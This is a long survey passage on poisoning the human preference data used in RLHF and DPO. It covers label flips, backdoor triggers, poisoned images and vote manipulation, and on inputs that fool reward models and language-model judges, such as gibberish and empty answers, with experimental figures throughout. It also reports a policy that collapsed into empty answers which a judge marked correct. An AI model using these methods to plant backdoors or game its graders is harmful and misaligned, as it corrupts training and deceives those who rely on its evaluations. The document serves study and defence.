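In their main experiment with real comparisons, Yang and colleagues randomly picked 7 out of 50. They calculated the policy DPO would produce with those 7 labels flipped and made it the target. Both search methods found exactly those 7 labels, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in about 0.14 milliseconds. After retraining, the poisoned policy was 0.224 away from the clean one, while the distance from the target in the paper's tests was about 0.012.

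This shows that the search works when a solution exists, as the researchers had ensured. It doesn't show that an attacker could reach a policy chosen for its harmful behaviour. The small distance from the target is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in related tests it hardly changed even when the search picked many of the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues explain that with so few comparisons, different sets of flips can lead to similar policies.

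### Whether RLHF or DPO is harder to poison

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods under a different attack. The attacker leaves the existing labels alone and adds new comparisons, and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference they like. This gives them more freedom than an attacker who can only flip labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) likewise treats corruption of labels alone as easier for the learner to handle than corruption of both features and labels.

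If there are no clean data and the attacker only has to come very close to the target policy, the results are roughly

comparisons that are enough for RLHF = λ × (length of target reward weights)² / 0.28

comparisons needed for DPO = λ × (distance from starting policy to target policy)² / 0.28

The distance is between the weights of the two policies. The number λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small during fitting or, in DPO, close to the starting policy's weights. This penalty is separate from the drift penalty τ.

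Suppose λ is 1, τ is 0.1 and the target is 5 units from the starting policy. If both methods use the same features, the target reward weights have a length of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. One added comparison is enough to redirect RLHF, but redirecting DPO requires about 90. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the starting policy.

However, most of the gap in this example comes from the penalty. Rewriting DPO's loss in terms of reward weights shows that the same λ is 1/τ² times as strong in DPO as in RLHF, or 100 times as strong here. If the developers lowered λ to 0.01 for DPO only, both methods would solve the same fitting problem and be equally hard to poison. This agrees with an earlier result, cited in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the possible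 reward functions and policies correspond exactly.

Comparing RLHF with DPO is less informative when the dataset includes clean data. With 1,000 clean comparisons, about 3,600 added ones would always be enough to redirect RLHF in this example. For DPO, the guaranteed minimum is 90 minus the number of clean comparisons, which is negative here and therefore uninformative. With 100,000 clean comparisons and λ = 1, the DPO minimum would be positive only if the target were more than 167 units away. Nika and colleagues argue that attackers usually want a policy very different from the starting one, but they don't measure such distances in real models.

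DPO is therefore provably harder to poison than RLHF only if the target is far away, the clean dataset is small and DPO's penalty is strong enough. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem doesn't show which method is harder to poison. Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work.

### Altering answers as they arrive

In the attacks so far, the dataset is complete before training starts, but in online RLHF the learner keeps trying new behaviour and asking people about it. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who intercepts people's answers before they reach the learner. The learner asks people to compare each new behaviour with a fixed baseline many times, then estimates the behaviour's reward from the share of comparisons it wins. The attacker leaves answers about the target behaviour alone and changes the rest to make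 all other behaviour look worthless.

One simulation used an 11-by-11 grid, where moving right was worth 0.8 on average and moving down was worth 0.2, the least of the five possible actions. The attacker wanted the learner to move down everywhere. The baseline for comparison was also a move down, so people answering honestly would prefer moving right about 65 per cent of the time. If moving right were worth nothing, they would prefer it 45 per cent of the time, so the attacker had to change at least 20 answers in every 100. With these changes, the learner came to prefer moving down.

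Once the learner had started to favour moving down, it tried other moves less often, so the attacker had fewer answers to change. The total number of attacks therefore grew more slowly than the number of moves. Yang, Lyu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of altered answers, which rises with the complexity of the reward function and the accuracy the attacker wants. But the attacker must see every question and be able to change any answer, which is more like controlling the labelling platform than being one of its annotators.

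The paper also proposes a defence, in which the learner raises its reward estimates to allow for tampering. The learner must know a limit on how many answers the attacker can change for each question. In the simulation, the defended learner chose the best move 97.72 per cent of the time, the same as an ordinary learner that nobody attacked. But the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion answers for each question, of which the attacker could change about 5 million. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who can change 20 answers in 100.

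### What changes in a large neural reward model

The calculations for fixed datasets assume linear rewards or log-linear policies, with features that don't change during training. Yang, Xu and Lai show that flipping a label still shifts a neural model's gradient by an exact amount, but this amount depends on the model's current weights. An attacker can work out which flips would make the gradient zero at a target set of weights, but training may end somewhere else because a neural model's loss can have many low points. RLHF then uses the poisoned reward model to train a policy, and the result also depends on the drift penalty and the training method.

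It isn't clear whether this makes attacks easier or harder. When the features are fixed, having more of them makes attacks harder, and large models have many. But Kusaka and colleagues also analyse models that learn their features during training. In the worst case, such a model could learn features that vary in only one way across all the pairs. The attacker would then have to match one total instead of thousands, as in the formality example. They think this is too pessimistic an estimate of real attacks, because training may never produce such features.

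Their language-model tests fall between these cases. DPO updated the whole model, but they chose the flips as if its initial features were fixed. The attack still made answers longer, so the linear calculation was a useful but inexact guide. To find out how many flips it takes to redirect a particular large model, researchers have to poison its training data and measure the result.

In this theory, the "minimum" is the fewest label flips needed to reproduce one exact reward function or policy. An attacker who only wants a chatbot to be ruder, and doesn't care how else it changes, may need fewer.

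These attackers, however, know the whole dataset and can flip any label in it, whereas a real annotator usually controls only their own share. Suppose an annotator in the formality example labels a random quarter of the 80 pairs. On average, honest labels in that quarter would give formal answers 17.5 of their 70 units. If the annotator chose the less formal answer every time, the total would fall to 52.5 and the weight would stay positive. This protection depends on the developers assigning pairs at random and on nobody labelling under several names. A person with two accounts, each labelling a quarter of the pairs, could lower the total to 35 and reverse the weight.

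## Experiments in poisoning human feedback

Researchers test how many false labels a language model can withstand by corrupting part of a public dataset of honest comparisons and training a model on the result. The attackers they have simulated range from someone who can write whole training examples to a chatbot user who can only type prompts and vote on the answers. The outcome depends on how much the attacker controls and on whether honest annotators have supplied any evidence about the prompts the attacker targets.

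### Annotators who plant a backdoor

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr simulated annotators who write prompts and choose between two answers but can't write the answers themselves. They used about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, in which real annotators had marked the less harmful answer. In a random subset of these comparisons, they added a secret trigger word to the end of the prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They trained reward models on this data, starting from versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

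Without poisoning, the reward models gave the less harmful answer the higher score in about 75 per cent of test pairs, averaged over the two model sizes, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the training data, or 212 comparisons, cut accuracy on triggered prompts to about 44 per cent, so the models scored the more harmful answer higher slightly more often than not. With 10 per cent poisoned, accuracy on these prompts fell to about 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that would result from reversing every original judgment. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 74 and 77 per cent at every level of poisoning, so developers who tested only ordinary prompts would have noticed nothing wrong.

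### Why a rare trigger needs so few examples

The 212 poisoned comparisons were a tiny share of the dataset, but they were its only examples of prompts with the trigger, because no honest annotator had used the secret word. Suppose a simple reward model has one weight for harmfulness in every prompt and a second that applies only when the trigger is present. The honest comparisons determine only the first weight, so the second depends entirely on the poisoned comparisons, which all push it in the same direction. Doubling the number of honest comparisons would halve the attacker's share of the data but leave the second weight unchanged.

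Without a trigger, an attacker needs enough false labels to outweigh the honest ones. In the earlier example with 80 pairs of more and less formal answers, the attacker had to flip at least 11 labels to outweigh the annotators who liked formality. Honest labels can also offset the attack if honest annotators happen to use the trigger. If they prefer the harmless answer 70 per cent of the time, 530 honest comparisons containing the trigger would cancel out the attacker's 212, because the harmless and harmful answers would each have 371 votes.

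A large reward model starts with no weight dedicated to the trigger and must learn to treat it as an exception. This doesn't seem difficult. Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, including a single character, and the attack on the reward model worked with all of them.

### Why the effect weakens before it reaches the chatbot

Users talk to the policy, not the reward model, so Rando and Tramèr trained policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models. They then compared the policies' answers with and without the trigger on 224 test prompts. The backdoor appeared in the policies only when at least 5 per cent of the data, about 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. That is ten times as many false labels as it took to push the reward model's accuracy below chance.

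One reason is that the attacker can't label the answers in the second stage of training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the policy produces, and this policy starts out tending to avoid harmful ones. The reward for harmful answers to triggered prompts has little effect if the policy rarely gives them.

The trigger also rarely appears when the policy is trained. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the annotators' prompts for this training, so with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, compared with one in 20 at 5 per cent. This rarity makes the policy harder to corrupt, although it helps the attacker corrupt the reward model.

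The drift penalty is a third obstacle. Suppose the starting policy gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 1,000, and τ is 1. If the poisoned reward model scores that answer 0.5 higher than a harmless one, the best policy gives it to only about 1.6 triggered prompts in 1,000. If the gap is 5, that rises to about 130 in 1,000. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap widened as they poisoned more of the data, even after accuracy on triggered prompts had nearly stopped falling.

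Smaller attacks could work with longer training or a narrower target. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, a backdoor appeared when the policy was trained on the prompts twice. It was weaker than the backdoor from a single pass with 5 per cent poisoned, even though training included more triggered prompts in total. An attack that poisoned only conversations about murder also succeeded at 3 per cent, but it had limited effect on other harmful topics.

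Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made a successful backdoor much more general. The backdoor carried over to unfamiliar prompts and topics after reinforcement learning, but not when Rando and Tramèr used the same poisoned data for ordinary supervised training, without a reward model.

Rando and Tramèr thought that controlling 5 per cent of the annotations might be impractical for an attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels, and they had to use answers that other models had written years earlier. Developers who repeatedly collect comparisons of their own model's latest answers might get different results.

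### Attackers who write the answers

Attackers have more control if they can add complete comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a label. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) used such comparisons to change the opinions a model expresses about a chosen person, company or other subject. In the Anthropic dataset, 2,000 poisoned comparisons made up 4.6 per cent of the total. Some paired an answer expressing the desired opinion with one expressing the opposite. Such pairs are efficient because the Bradley–Terry model learns only from the differences between answers, so when two answers differ in little except opinion, the label is evidence about hardly anything else.

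*PoisonBench* (2024) tests many language models against attacks made only through preference data. Some of the attacks aim to make a model mention particular content, such as a brand or a politician. Others aim to make it worse in one respect, such as helpfulness, when a trigger appears. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), summarising the results in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that even small amounts of poison affected the models' behaviour, and that models often responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training. Developers who suspect a backdoor may therefore find it without guessing the exact trigger, but users may also set it off by accident.

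A trigger can also be a topic instead of a word. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the comparisons used for DPO to make a model criticise AI when answering questions related to it, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The poisoning made both models in the experiment more likely to do this on new prompts. The models had learned to rank the attacker's answers above the alternatives in the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

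DPO has no separate reward model, so this loss must have a different cause from the one in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. A likely cause is that DPO compares only two of the many answers a model could write. If training makes the attacker's answer a thousand times more probable and leaves the other unchanged, the training loss falls sharply. But if the attacker's answer started with a probability of one in a billion, the model will still write it only once in a million attempts.

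### Backdoors in models trained with DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, gave the attacker the same powers as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment and used the same comparisons, but trained with DPO. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also selected the comparisons to poison more carefully, by first training a model on clean data and then picking those in which it favoured the chosen answer most strongly.

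GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning a carefully selected 0.5 per cent of comparisons gave an average rating of 3.42. Poisoning a random 0.5 per cent gave 2.26, and it took a random 4 per cent to reach 3.43. Careful selection therefore seemed to make each poisoned comparison about eight times as effective. The estimate is rough because the ratings were noisy. Poisoning a random 5 per cent gave a lower rating, 2.93, than a random 4 per cent.

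Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5 per cent with the 4 to 5 per cent that earlier attacks on RLHF needed, but their attack depended on repeated training. After two passes, the carefully chosen 0.5 per cent gave a rating of 2.09, hardly above the 1.99 for a random choice. Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent came from a single pass of reinforcement learning, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

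DPO may still give this kind of attacker an advantage. It trains the policy directly on the poisoned answers, whereas in RLHF the policy learns from scores for answers it writes itself. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness, which worked about as well as choosing at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF make careful selection less effective.

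The attacker needs the whole dataset and a model similar to the developers' to select which comparisons to poison. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 per cent of the comparisons most useful to the attacker, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who guessed wrongly about the developers' model could therefore lose much of the advantage of selecting comparisons.

Weakening the drift penalty made the attack more effective. This supports the earlier warning that lowering τ may not protect developers, even though it raises the theoretical minimum number of flips.

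When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without adding a trigger, the attack became far less efficient. Flipping a carefully chosen 25 per cent of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 per cent, and they considered even 25 per cent impractical. Without a trigger, the false labels had to outweigh unaltered labels on similar prompts, and the attack had to make the model more harmful on prompts in general.

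### Attackers who can only change labels

Developers often give annotators both the prompt and the answers. A malicious annotator then can't insert a secret word, but can still look for prompts and answers that suit their purpose. Yang and colleagues note that flipping labels in such a fixed dataset affects the policy less directly than falsifying a numerical reward would.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack on answer length that Kusaka and colleagues later made more efficient. Users often pay for a chatbot by the amount of text it produces, so someone might profit from longer answers. The attack, called RankPoison, flips labels where the rejected answer was much longer, but avoids pairs that a clean reward model scores as clearly different in safety. Wang and colleagues applied it to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained LLaMA-7B, an early open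 model from Meta.

Flipping 5 per cent of the labels with RankPoison raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73 per cent of prompts. When Wang and colleagues instead chose at random among pairs with a longer rejected answer, the average was 74 tokens, and harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 13.7 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for RankPoison. In another test, flipping 5 per cent of the labels to favour exclamation marks raised the rate at which they appeared in answers from 1.7 to 76 per cent.

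Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the extra length to questions that began with a common word. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.15 per cent of these questions, and to 54.37 per cent of other prompts. Answers to the triggered questions grew by about 16 tokens on average, but answers to other prompts also grew, by about 9. Without the trigger, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5 to 14.3 per cent, which developers might well notice.

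In this attack, fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained the common word, so flipping 5 per cent of all labels meant flipping more than a fifth of the labels on those prompts. The honest labels on the same prompts still counteracted the attack. Rando and Tramèr's attack used a secret word, so no honest labels counteracted it, but their attackers had to be able to change prompts as well as labels.

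In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants only to raise or lower the score of one particular answer. Their simplest attack flips labels on the answers most similar to the target. On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, flipping about 90 labels (0.3 per cent) moved the lowest-scoring answer above all the others they tested.

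Wu and colleagues then chose another target at random and trained a policy with RLHF. Before the attack, the policy gave the target answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It gave that answer 93 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of labels flipped, and 99 per cent of the time with 5 per cent flipped. These figures come from a single training run.

The attack lost far less of its effect between the reward model and the policy than it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. This is probably partly because Wu and colleagues' policy had to learn only one answer, not a general willingness to give harmful ones. The dataset also made the attack easier. It repeated a limited set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons involved near copies of the target, and flipping their labels also changed the target's score. The attack might work less well on a more varied dataset.

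The same method was less successful in some other settings. In two simulated robot tasks, flipping 10 per cent of the labels raised the target above only slightly more than half of the alternatives. In a set of product reviews, flipping 5 per cent was enough to raise it above all of them when the reward model was a neural network, but 10 per cent was needed when the model was linear. This is evidence from one dataset that neural reward models are easier to poison than the linear ones in the theory.

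The attackers in both studies could usually see every comparison before choosing which labels to flip. When Wu and colleagues hid part of the data from the attacker in the robot tasks and in Atari games, the attack became less successful, but only gradually.

### Poisoned images that honest annotators choose

An attacker may not need to control the labels. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who submits pairs of images for honest annotators to compare. Their attack, BadReward, exploits a difference between what people see and what the reward model receives. A reward model for images usually relies on a ready-made encoder, a program that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Small changes to the pixels in a picture of a fruit bowl can make its numbers resemble those of a picture of strawberries, while the picture still looks normal to people.

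The attacker pairs the altered picture with a worse one. Annotators honestly choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to associate fruit with the numbers for strawberries. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then gives high scores to pictures that really contain strawberries. In a small test by Duan and colleagues, three annotators compared 120 pairs. A majority preferred the altered picture in 92 per cent of the pairs, and the annotators flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the altered pictures as suspicious.

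Duan and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of the comparisons in pursuit of six aims, including adding blood to pictures of traffic accidents and making chief executives bald. They used two open image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and trained each with reinforcement learning and, separately, with a version of DPO. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of fruit pictures that contained strawberries rose from 6 per cent to 90 per cent after reinforcement learning and to 97 per cent after DPO. One SDXL result matched that 97 per cent, and no result in the study was higher.

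The attempt to make Stable Diffusion draw cats in the style of Japanese animation failed. After reinforcement learning, only 2 per cent of its cat pictures were in this style, although the poisoned reward models clearly favoured it. Before the attack, Stable Diffusion had produced none in 256 attempts. SDXL had used the style in 4 per cent of its pictures, and the same attack raised this to 53 per cent. Duan and colleagues think that Stable Diffusion produced the style so rarely that reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. This supports the idea that poisoning a reward model sometimes doesn't affect the policy because the policy never produces the rewarded behaviour. DPO, which doesn't need the policy to produce the behaviour first, raised Stable Diffusion's share to 16 per cent.

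This attacker needs less power over the labels than a corrupt annotator does, but more technical knowledge. They have to know which encoder the developers use and have a copy of it. Duan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can get images into the annotation process, and say they can't verify this for real systems.

### Users who can only type prompts and vote

The weakest attacker in these experiments is an ordinary user who writes prompts and gives answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether such a user could teach a model false facts. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results with Qwen 2.5-7B. Most of their training used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons between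 answers.

Votes can only strengthen or weaken what a model writes, so a user can't promote a false statement that the model never makes. A vote also has little effect if the model already makes the statement every time it gets a certain prompt. Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that the model would sometimes answer with a true statement and sometimes with a false one, and marked the false ones as good. They hoped the model would later repeat the false statement in response to ordinary questions.

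The training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them (10 per cent) poisoned. The false facts were about an imaginary animal. The study also tested a more powerful attacker, who could insert false examples directly into the training data, to find out how much the model could learn in principle. The table shows the two kinds of access separately.

| Attacker's access | False option chosen in two-option questions | False answers to open-ended questions |
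|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 5% | |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and votes only | 51% | The model returned to its original answers |
| Prompts and votes only, with the later question included in the prompt | 65% | The model returned to its original answers |

The user-only attack clearly changed the model, but the figure of 51 per cent is close to chance, so the model had stopped favouring the correct option without firmly adopting the false one. When the model had to answer in its own words, attacks with up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40 per cent of them poisoned, did not make it repeat the false facts. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time.

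The attack worked better when the model could already produce the behaviour. In another test, Hillel and colleagues rewarded code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model wrote such code in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks. Its earlier training data presumably contained plenty of similar code, so the votes only had to make the behaviour more common. This resembles the contrast between SDXL and Stable Diffusion, except that here the users had to teach the model to use the behaviour in a new context.

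Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on the imaginary animal with DPO and describe the effects as comparable to those with KTO, but the numbers were much smaller. The model gave the false option 11 per cent of the time in two-option questions and made false statements in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. The attack is therefore possible with DPO, but this experiment gives little reason to think it is as strong as with KTO.

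### Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

If an attack requires corrupting a fixed share of the data, large companies have some protection, because 5 per cent of a million comparisons is 50,000. If an attack requires a fixed number of corrupted comparisons, such as 200, one determined person could supply them all, and collecting more honest data would not help.

Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and their proportion separately when they taught a model false financial news. Before the attack, the model chose the false option in 34 per cent of two-option questions. As few as 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. When 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false option 73 per cent of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest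 that the ordinary examples, which concerned other matters, did little to counteract the poisoned ones.

Results from other kinds of training are similar. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, about 43 times as many as the smallest, but planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents. They found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. But their models learned by predicting text, not from people's preferences, so the results don't show what would happen when a separate reward model is used to train a policy.

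The number of poisoned examples should matter most when the honest data have no bearing on the attacker's target. This is true of a secret trigger, and nearly true of an imaginary animal or a specific piece of false news. When honest annotators have labelled similar cases, the attacker has to outweigh them, so the poisoned share of the data matters. In the example about formality, a dataset twice as large would require twice as many flipped labels. Making a chatbot ruder to everyone is therefore much harder in a large dataset than making it rude about a single obscure company.

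RLHF complicates this, because the share also determines how often the policy practises on triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their two-pass test that the share mattered more than the total amount of practice. But they kept the dataset size fixed, so in their other tests the number of poisoned comparisons rose with the share. To separate the effects of number and share, researchers would have to add honest comparisons while keeping the number of poisoned ones constant, then train both a reward model and a policy. If the explanations here are right, the backdoor would remain in the reward model but gradually disappear from the policy.

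### What outsiders do not know about commercial systems

Researchers ran these attacks on their own copies of open models, mostly with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in resistance between those two sizes, but the range is too narrow to predict the resistance of much larger models.

It is even less certain how much access attackers would have to commercial training data. Providers do train on users' feedback, as OpenAI confirmed in its account of a faulty 2025 update to GPT-4o, but outsiders don't know how many votes survive filtering or how providers combine them with other data. Hillel and colleagues, who reported their attack to major providers, acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. Rando and Tramèr's attack required the same annotator to write a prompt and label its answers, and it required the company to reuse annotators'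 prompts to train the policy. It isn't public whether companies do either.

Duan and colleagues found that every image generator in their survey with a public technical report since August 2025 used RLHF or a related method. The reports show that this training stage exists, but not that an outsider could reach the people who label its data. Replacing human labels with automatic checks wouldn't remove the danger entirely, since *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted backdoors in models trained with such checks.

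Providers could reduce some of this uncertainty without revealing their data. The most useful figure to publish would be the maximum number of training examples one account or annotator can contribute. If the limit were 10, an attack that needs 200 examples would take at least 20 accounts, and the provider might notice them working together.

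## Inputs that a finished reward model scores wrongly

A reward model can give high scores to bad answers even if every annotator was honest and careful. Developers train it on the kinds of answers that language models ordinarily write, so its scores for anything else are extrapolations.

Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they explained more. A simple reward model might learn to add 0.01 for each word, which works well for answers of that length. But a 3,000-word answer that repeats one paragraph would score 27 points more than a good answer of 300 words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large means people would almost never choose the shorter answer. The annotators compared no answers that long, so the data contains no evidence against this prediction.

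A large reward model responds to many features besides length, so it can make mistakes in many more ways. These mistakes seldom show up in ordinary answers, but a program that tries many answers and favours those with high scores will tend to find them.

### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find meaningless text that a reward model scores highly. This attack model writes an answer, and a fixed substitution turns the answer into nonsense by replacing its tokens with unrelated ones. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes the attack model more likely to write answers that led to high scores. The attacker needs no access to the reward model beyond its scores.

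The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A second target from the same series was built on a Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutions. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other read the attack model's tokens using a different model's vocabulary. They compared the results with the answers OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to 100 prompts.

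| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so these reward models don't favour nonsense in general. The attack model had to find particular patterns that they scored highly. Before the attack model had any training, its shuffled text outscored GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model only about 1 per cent of the time. Some of the patterns also depended on length. Cutting one set of attacks from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7, so a test with shorter pieces of the same text would have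 missed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues did not try any defence, though they suggest training reward models on the nonsense their method finds. They tested only two reward models, both fairly small and from one developer, so it isn't clear how common the weakness is.

The top-ranked model's failure is less surprising given that a benchmark checks a fixed set of answers, while training keeps producing new ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that testing reward models on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the resulting policies much less well than testing them on examples from the policies' own training.

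### Empty answers that fool language-model judges

Developers sometimes use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model that outputs a number. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in language models used as judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge was marking many of them correct although they only announced that a solution would follow. The researchers then gave ten empty answers of this kind, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent, Claude 4 12.4 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 per cent. Some individual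 rates were much higher than these averages. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the correct answer 57.7 per cent of the time.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The judge accepted 0.1 per cent of empty answers and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The starting model accepted 12.6 per cent of empty answers, and a judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1 per cent. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

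Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking a majority vote of five attempts lowered the rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for a 72-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. A larger judge didn't reliably help either. Within one family of models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined accuracy and resistance better than those with 32 or 72 billion.

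Hiding the question from the judge cut the largest model's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on simple arithmetic. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a possible reason: judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of grading the answer in front of them, and larger models do this more. Outside mathematics, the rate fell from 51.4 to 4.9 per cent on one set of questions but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on another. A judge also often needs to see questions outside mathematics to grade the answers.

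Newer judges are better, but not consistently. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, including two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of them but accepted one punctuation mark as the correct answer to 84.7 per cent of mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5 per cent of problems.

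### Rewording tests and adversarial training

Developers can also look for errors by changing questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typing errors and new formatting, to an earlier version of RewardBench. In that benchmark's mathematics section, the correct solutions always presented the final result in one format and the incorrect ones in another. Swapping the formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the format.

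Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, rewording cut an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6 to 54.1 per cent, and the new model's from 66.4 to 57.7 per cent. The new model was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate on the reworded questions. The paper describes the drop in accuracy as roughly halved, but slightly more than half of that improvement comes from the new model's lower accuracy on the original questions.

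Rewording tests find only the errors that someone thought to look for. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to search for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. The adversary maximises

target's score − λ × second reward model's score

as long as the target's score is above its average for ordinary answers. The number λ, usually greater than 1, makes a low score from the second model count for more, so that the two models disagree about whether the answer is good, not just about how good it is.

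The attack worked on reward models with up to 340 billion parameters. When people compared the adversary's answers with answers that the target had scored lower, they judged the adversary's worse in 79 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the target. One target gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

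To correct these errors, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each matching one of the adversary's answers with an ordinary answer labelled as better. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. In a simulated test, however, their best quality was only slightly higher. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

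Adversarial training found errors that nobody had listed in advance, but it can't find errors that both reward models share. It also searched only among answers that a language model would write as ordinary text, which excludes the nonsense in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A reward model that does well against one kind of search may therefore still fail against another.

### Overoptimisation without an attacker

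Ordinary training can find the same kinds of error by accident, and so can people who try many answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that the more answers an attack samples from a chatbot, the more likely it is that a judge will wrongly label one as harmful. If a judge mislabels one harmless answer in 100, a tester who collects 100 harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

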